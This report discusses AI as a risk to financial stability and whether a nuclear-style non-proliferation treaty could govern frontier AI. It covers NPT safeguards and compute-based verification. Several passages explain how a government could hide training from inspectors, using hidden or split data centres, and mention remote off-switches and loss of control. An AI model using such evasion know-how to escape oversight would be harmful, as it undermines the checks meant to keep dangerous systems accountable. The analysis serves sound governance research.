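|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI investment | Capital and liquidity requirements, monitoring of banks' links to private credit | American share prices, and most borrowing from funds instead of banks |
| AI in trading and banking | Supervision of how banks use AI, AI Act rules for consumer credit, kill switches at trading firms | Foreign hedge funds, and similar models at many firms |
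| AI-assisted cyberattack | The 2024 test, the July letter and action plans, penetration tests, the EBA's recommendations | Attackers abroad, and models that anyone can download |
| Dependence on a few AI companies | Banks' own checks of suppliers, DORA's oversight of critical providers | A foreign government's order to cut off access |

Most of the new measures address cyberattacks, although in Venice Lagarde had talked in most detail about the stock market. This is partly because the ECB has powers over banks' computers but not over American share prices. It is also because Mythos changed the outlook for cybersecurity within weeks, while supervisors had been preparing for falling markets since 2008.

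Capital is banks' main protection against a fall in AI investment because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. According to the ECB, banks' equity stood at 16.1% of risk-weighted assets at the 2025 review. Supervisors required or recommended 11.2% for 2026, so banks had a margin of almost five percentage points on average. Their direct exposure to AI looks small. In its November paper for the finance ministers, the ECB put AI-related lending at about €62 billion, or 1.2% of banks' total commitments to companies. If half of that were lost, more than a hundred banks would share a loss of €31 billion.

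The ECB's estimate leaves out indirect lending, including loans through off-balance-sheet vehicles, and some data centres that official statistics classify as real estate, so the true exposure could be considerably larger. The ECB warned that banks "would not be immune" if there was trouble with AI companies' debts or at private credit funds.

AI in trading has received the least attention. Supervisors can examine one bank's model and find nothing wrong with it, because the problem appears only when many firms use similar models and sell together. To spot this risk in advance, supervisors would need to know which models banks, hedge funds and asset managers use, and no single authority in Europe supervises all three.

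## How nuclear non-proliferation works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main Cold War agreement of the kind Lagarde pointed to in Venice. Most of the world's states have promised under it never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s, though the treaty is only one of the reasons. The treaty is in poor shape. Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's most dangerous uranium since June 2025, and in May 2026 the treaty's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a joint statement.

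### Why two adversaries wanted the same treaty

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the time, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them, and China followed in 1964. Both superpowers had reason to stop more countries from getting them. A war between two small nuclear powers could draw the superpowers in, and allies with their own bombs would be harder to control.

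The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. The Soviet Union refused to accept a treaty that allowed it. The Americans eventually dropped the proposal, and the Soviets accepted that American weapons could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty, even though they were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Neither had to trust the other very much, because the treaty mainly restricted third countries and left both arsenals intact.

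### The bargain

The third countries wanted something in return, namely help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, contains these main promises:

- Article I: States with nuclear weapons will not hand them, or control over them, to anyone, and will not help other states to make them.
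- Article II: The other states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III: States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Members may export such material, and the special equipment for processing it, to these states only under safeguards.
- Article IV: All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those that can will help others to develop it.
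- Article VI: All members will negotiate "in good faith" to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organization with ties to the UN, checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does this through accounting and inspections known as safeguards.

The bargain is unequal. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the group to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The five states do not have to accept inspections, although they let the IAEA check selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. The treaty sets no deadline for the disarmament negotiations it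 promises.

A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It could therefore acquire most of the technology for a bomb while a member in good standing and then withdraw. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### Safeguards step by step

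A country without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a plant that handles plutonium. It must also hand over the design, which inspectors use to work out how someone could remove material and where to measure it. Once the plant is running, the operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and the government reports them to the IAEA.

Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras where material could leave. If a seal is unbroken, they have less need to measure the contents again. About once a year, the operator measures all the material in the plant, and inspectors compare the results with the accounts.

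Inspectors can do much of their checking by random sampling. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants 8 kg has to empty four drums, and inspectors who measure 44 drums chosen at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty drum. In a 2001 glossary, the IAEA classed 90% as a high probability of detection and 20% as a low one.

If the numbers don't match or the country refuses access, the IAEA asks for an explanation, because the cause may be innocent. If the explanation isn't good enough, the agency's director general reports the problem to its 35-country board. The board can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states vetoes them.

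### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists the current amounts, and the 2001 edition lists the target detection times. The agency may set longer detection times for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

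| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Target time for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
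| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A country that had prepared everything else in secret could turn plutonium metal into bomb components within ten days, well before the one-month target. The quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

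### A worked material balance

To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what is there:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 100 kg, adds 800 kg and ships out 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but the operator measures 105 kg, so 5 kg is missing.

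A gap of 5 kg does not mean that anyone took plutonium, because some sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. For this kind of plant, the IAEA expects a typical measurement error (standard deviation) of 1%, or about 8 kg if it applies to the 800 kg processed. A gap this size is therefore unremarkable. But the typical error is as large as the amount the inspectors are looking for.

If the IAEA accepts a false alarm in 5% of cases and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kg, it should raise the alarm when more than 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 kg appears to be missing. If someone has taken 8 kg, the chance that the measured gap exceeds that is only about 26%. For a 90% chance of detection, the thief would have to take about 23 kg, nearly enough for three bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is 80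 kg.

Monthly balances help because each covers less material. If the typical error fell to 1 kg, inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kg in a single month. Someone who took less than a kilogram a month would be harder to catch, especially if the same instrument error recurred every time. Partly for this reason, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. An ordinary power reactor is much easier to check, because its fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

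### The Additional Protocol and export controls

Accounting can reveal a gap in the material a country has declared, but not a secret plant that has its own supply. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a large secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The programme's full extent emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that helps it check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. The protocol is voluntary, and according to the IAEA, 136 countries had brought it into force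 by about 2021. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Export controls make a secret plant harder to build. In 1971, a group of supplier countries led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger began drawing up a "trigger list" of items that exporters may sell to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. In 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted stricter guidelines. The guidelines now also cover dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

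Each government enforces the guidelines through its own laws, so a smuggler can look for the country with the weakest enforcement. From the 1980s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan and his network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### The treaty's record

*Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* counts 191 states that have joined the treaty, nearly every country in the world. Besides the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, only India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it. The total of nine is well below Kennedy's 15 to 25, but he was warning of what could happen, so the comparison does not prove much.

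South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. The IAEA went through years of production records to check that no enriched uranium was missing. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, but it disarmed mostly because the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also joined in the 1990s, and by 1996 they had sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which may make other countries less willing to give up nuclear weapons.

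North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The safeguards had detected the problem, but years of negotiations and sanctions failed to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. As of 2022, inspectors had not had access to any site there since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

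India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building weapons. They accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

### Iran

In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran, which says its programme is peaceful, had just told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

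ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) put the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

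On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto sanctions. By then the United States and Iran had been fighting a new war for more than six months. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the treaty.

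Supporters of the 2025 attacks can point out that inspections had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium almost to weapons grade, and that the bombs destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant then known to be operating. But the attacks also ended inspections of those sites, and the enriched uranium may have survived. Other governments might now worry that telling inspectors about a plant makes it easier to bomb.

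### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. But China is expanding its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The nuclear powers can reply that Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline for disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries frustrated by the lack of progress adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

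NPT members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, less than four weeks before Lagarde spoke in Venice. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final document forward because there was no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was the draft's statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

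Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) was less alarmed, noting in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences had deadlocked over a single regional issue. Failure has no direct legal effect, since the treaty stays in force and inspections continue where countries allow them. Delegates still expressed general support for the treaty. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that the divisions went beyond Iran and persisted six months later over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

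### How much the treaty has achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had less effect than its large membership suggests. Most members lacked the industry and money to build a bomb, or saw no need for one. Sweden had the industry and money and studied building a bomb for years, but abandoned the idea in the 1960s, partly because of the cost. Countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons tended to stay out of the treaty or cheat.

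Alliances probably explain much of the restraint among rich countries. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and stopped when the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. It had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, but the American threat seems to have mattered more.

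Fear of attack may also have deterred some governments, but an attack can backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into its secret programme.

The treaty's own effect is clearest between rivals that could each build a bomb but would prefer that neither did. If building one takes two years and inspectors would notice an attempt within a month, the other country would have at least 23 months to respond and would not need to start first. Without inspections, each might start just in case. The treaty also makes outside pressure easier, because when a country breaks its promise, exporters can refuse to sell to it and other governments are more willing to support sanctions.

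Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, so how much it limited the spread of nuclear weapons is a matter of judgement. It probably had a substantial effect on countries that could build a bomb but were undecided, and a small effect on those determined to have one. If American allies lose confidence in American protection, their choices will show how much of their restraint was due to the treaty.

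## Whether the nuclear model fits AI

In Venice, Lagarde asked for AI governance similar to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements, but no outlet reported a treaty text, an inspectorate or a list of limits. The comparison works best for training the largest models, which takes thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. It works much worse once a model exists, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. An agreement might delay the spread of dangerous hacking abilities by some months, and banks could use that time to repair their software. The agreement would do little about a stock market crash or about trading systems that all sell at once.

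*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce an AI agreement, divides such agreements into rules, an institution that settles disputes and punishes violations, and mechanisms for checking compliance. Since Venice, Lagarde has named the countries she most wants to take part and warned of an AI that nobody can switch off. She does not seem to have proposed any specific rules, institution or mechanisms.

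### What to limit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to define. Nobody has an equally clear definition of a dangerous AI model. An agreement could address the danger directly by limiting what models can do, but testers can overlook an ability. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that even if inspectors prove that a model scored below a limit on some test, nobody may know whether the limit makes the world safer.

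Most proposals therefore limit chips and training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Like enriched uranium, the best AI chips are physical, scarce and very hard to make. In March, Lagarde described the bottlenecks in chip production, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. They include ASML's machines and the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the final production.

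Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in restricting that access. But Chhabra is right that access can be controlled, because a government can block shipments of chips much more easily than the spread of ideas.

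### Counting calculations

The calculations in a training run are easy to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is about 30 times the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, a threshold the developer would pass on the third day.

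Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless developers solve problems they are not on track to solve. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

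| Limit | Calculations | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Time needed with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | About 320 | 7 hours |
| AI Act | 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 3 days |

The limits also have different purposes. A developer that crosses the AI Act's threshold has to test its model and reduce the risks, whereas one that crossed the 10²⁴ limit would break an international ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are below the AI Act's threshold, but a new training run of either size would be illegal under the draft agreement.

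To enforce their limits, Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But they could reach 10²² in 18 days, so a small group could cross the monitoring limit without exceeding the chip limit.

### What the count misses

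Nuclear accounting detects theft by comparing how much plutonium should be in a store with how much is there. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same check would show nothing missing. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief can then give copies to any number of people, who can use the model without having to train one.

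Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but has also said that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Those models are the hardest case for a treaty because their developers publish the weights.

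More efficient training causes another problem. Suppose the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and after that anyone could build its equal without crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more computing power. In a speech the ECB published in November 2025, Lagarde said the computing power behind AI models had been doubling every six months, or growing sixteenfold in two years. A fixed threshold would soon apply to many ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt more dangerous models, and lowering it would burden more developers of harmless models.

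The count also leaves out the computing it takes to run a model. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Suppose an attacker steals a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and has it process 10 billion tokens to look for flaws in banking software. That takes 2 × 10²¹ calculations, a five-thousandth of the AI Act's threshold, and a hundred chips could do them overnight. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale.

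### Who would inspect

OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA a few weeks later. Such an agency would have to answer harder questions than whether a drum still contains plutonium. Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's own framework and concluded that inspectors would have to check four claims:

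- The developer produced its models in the way it says it did.
- The models pass the required tests.
- The known data centres are doing nothing else.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do it in whichever way is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false training records but only 30% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre, and inspectors will have a 30% chance of catching it.

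Inspectors could check training records by repeating part of the work, one of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If a developer saved its model 1,000 times during training, inspectors could pick some of the intervals between saves at random, redo the calculations and see whether they arrive at the next saved version. If the developer had faked 50 intervals, inspectors who repeated 45 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. But repeating 45 intervals of the 100,000-chip run would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, 4.5% of the total, so the agency would need about 4,500 chips of its own for 90 days to check one large model.

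To check whether a known data centre is doing anything else, inspectors could measure its electricity use and estimate how much computing it has done. As at a plutonium plant, measurement error could hide what they are looking for. If their typical error is 5%, the uncertainty for the 100,000-chip cluster is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is more than the AI Act's threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a secret training run would have to be more than four times the threshold for inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

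Large hidden data centres are easier to find than small ones. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 3,200 chips that could reach the AI Act's threshold in 90 days need less than 5 megawatts, no more than a large factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Twenty groups of 16 chips could reach the proposed ban's 10²⁴ threshold in 90 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster.

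Many of the tools for closer checks do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists physical inspection, power monitoring and export controls among the methods governments could use now. The tools a treaty would need most are still in development, including meters built into chips, proof that a training run happened as described, and remote off-switches. At a June 2025 hearing, a member of Congress described a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips, according to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). Those checks would help with smuggled chips but would not show what a chip is being used for.

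Researchers are working on that too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors can check the operator's account against it. The method would not detect undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Methods that rely on people could start soonest, but they fail if everyone involved in a violation stays loyal.

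Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI inspections than for nuclear ones, because an inspector who can read a model's weights might be able to copy the model, while weighing a drum of plutonium doesn't give an inspector any of the material. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that can confirm compliance without showing inspectors the weights, code or training data.

### After a breach

The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto any punishment against themselves. Scher and colleagues would instead use sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a violator's AI projects. They accept that nothing would work without both countries. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

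A violation of an AI agreement might be impossible to undo. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and let inspectors trace the uranium through its production records, but a government that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy. An AI agreement would therefore have to focus more on preventing violations than on correcting them. That would be difficult, because a large cluster can cross the AI Act's training-compute threshold in three days.

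### The case for controlling chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for borrowing heavily from nuclear policy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking each one and punishing smugglers. They also propose protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models.

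These controls are meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, not to disarm the United States or China. In this respect the proposal resembles the 1968 treaty, which the superpowers could accept because it mainly restricted others. The proposal also suits banks, since many of the criminals who attack them could not afford to train a frontier model. They would need to steal one, rent one or wait for a free one, and the proposal would make stealing and renting harder.

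Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument: a great power will fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, so it will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even bomb the data centres and power plants. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently, and that threatening it could lead to war. A commenter on Hendrycks's post about the proposal, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, doubted that cyberattacks could disable dozens of large data centres for more than a few weeks. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is another reason for caution, because it ended inspections there. A government that expects an attack on its data centres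 will want to hide them, but an inspection agency would need to know where they are.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject non-proliferation as the main defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that it is infeasible to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. As it falls, governments would have to monitor more and more people to maintain the same restrictions.

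They also think non-proliferation creates new dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many services will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw can affect them all. If the restrictions fail, through a leak or a breakthrough that makes training cheap, a society that relied on them will have few other defences. They instead recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, this includes faster patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and help for hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies.

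In 2026 they returned to the nuclear comparison in a second essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive, they wrote, but at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months. They pointed to American export controls on encryption software, a technology that now protects online banking. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back those controls.

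Their claim that there is no physical bottleneck is overstated. Chips limit who can train a frontier model and how many copies a thief can run at once, though not who can copy one. In 2025, they also argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless this changed. The European Systemic Risk Board has since concluded that attackers have the advantage for now, which weakens that argument.

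But even a few months can be valuable. If a model can find flaws that no earlier model could, defenders who get it four months before criminals can search their most important systems and install patches first. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They consider testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips modest. They object mainly to licences for models, bans on open weights and other powers that governments would have to keep expanding.

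So the two camps are closer on cybersecurity than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about where governments will put their effort. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions appeal to governments because a president acting alone can impose them on a few companies, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The ECB's July letter is an example of the resilience approach, and banks would need to take the steps in it with or without a treaty.

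### The June directive and peaceful access

Lagarde called the June suspension "a clear reminder of Europe's profound vulnerability", as Il Sole 24 Ore reported, and in the same speech asked for an agreement like those on non-proliferation. But the American directive of 12 June was an attempt to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, and Europe lost access because of it. Countries that export nuclear technology also refuse some sales, but they have published guidelines that they agreed among themselves, whereas the American government decided alone in June. Fortune (2026) described American policy that summer as restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems "with few rules or transparency".

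Lagarde's position is consistent if she objects to how the decision was made, not to every restriction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb and accept safeguards. On the same model, Europe could accept limits on frontier AI and inspections of its data centres in return for reliable access.

That bargain would be harder to keep for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a supplier can sell reactor fuel without selling bomb material. But an AI model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. The supplier can reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and monitoring how customers use it, much as Russia supplies fuel to Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes it back after use. But the supplier can then also switch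 the model off, which is what Lagarde was worried about.

The nuclear treaty doesn't oblige any particular company or country to sell, either. Partly for this reason, the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get fuel in the normal way. An equivalent for AI might be a copy of a frontier model in a guarded European data centre, which banks and hospitals could use if their supplier cut them off. The United States would have to trust Europe never to leak the model or use it for attacks, so such a reserve is unlikely for the most dangerous models, though it could work for slightly older ones.

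A more modest promise would be 30 days' notice before any cut-off. Banks could switch to their backups in that time, but a government that believes criminals are misusing a model will not want to wait a month. An exemption for banks and payment systems seems more realistic. It would help them even in an emergency, as long as officials had approved them in advance and every member knew the criteria.

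### What an agreement would do for financial stability

Of the ways AI could trigger a financial crisis, such an agreement could do most about cyberattacks. If it kept the best hacking models away from criminals for six months longer, banks could use each new model to search their software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. This would work only if banks had access to the models, and they would lose their lead whenever someone stole one. The agreement would do less to hold back hostile states with their own AI developers.

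An agreement that limited who may train large models could make banks' dependence worse unless it also guaranteed access. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that such limits would leave banks with even fewer suppliers.

Limits on training would hardly affect AI in trading. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, programs learned to hold back from competing with each other. These programs used simple tables of estimated profits and would fall far below any training threshold. Funds could also cause a fire sale with models already available.

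A strict treaty could itself turn the boom in AI investment into the fall that Lagarde feared. Companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres on the assumption that demand for computing will keep growing. If governments suddenly banned large training runs, the centres could still serve customers, but some might never earn enough to repay their loans. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could reduce the shock by announcing limits well in advance and tightening them gradually.

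### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The Next Web wrote that neither the G7 nor any existing institution provides the coordinated response Lagarde wants. Two organizations come fairly close for the financial part of the problem, and the ECB, the United States and China belong to both.

The central bank governors of ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974 in response to the failure of Herstatt Bank. The West German authorities had closed the bank on 26 June, after it had received German marks from other banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. The committee has no legal power. Its members agree on minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank needs, and then put them into their own laws. More than 100 countries adopted its first capital standard, from 1988, though most had no seat on the committee.

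The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, monitors the whole financial system and coordinates the authorities responsible for it. It too works through recommendations and peer pressure. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The FSB has already called for stronger safeguards against AI threats, according to The Next Web. At Sintra, Breeden also urged central banks to build resilience and cooperate globally.

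These bodies could act without a new treaty. The Basel Committee could set a common standard for how quickly banks must patch serious flaws, or require them to test a backup that does not depend on the same AI supplier. The FSB could collect data on which models banks and funds use, which no single European authority can do now, and publish a list of the AI companies the financial system depends on most. These steps would address the risks of shared models and dependence on a few AI companies better than limits on training would.

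Their weakness is enforcement. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers found that the EU's capital rules fell materially short of the agreed standard, and nobody could fine the EU for it. The committee also took until 2017 to finish its response to the 2008 crisis. Neither organization has authority over AI developers, so neither can keep a dangerous model from spreading. They are a better precedent for making banks resilient than for governing AI itself, and Lagarde has asked for both.

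### How far companies and governments have moved

During 2026, the leading AI companies have moved towards accepting limits on AI development. About a week before Lagarde spoke in Venice, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a creature so slow that it takes a day to say hello. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

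On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). More than 1,300 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not demand an immediate pause.

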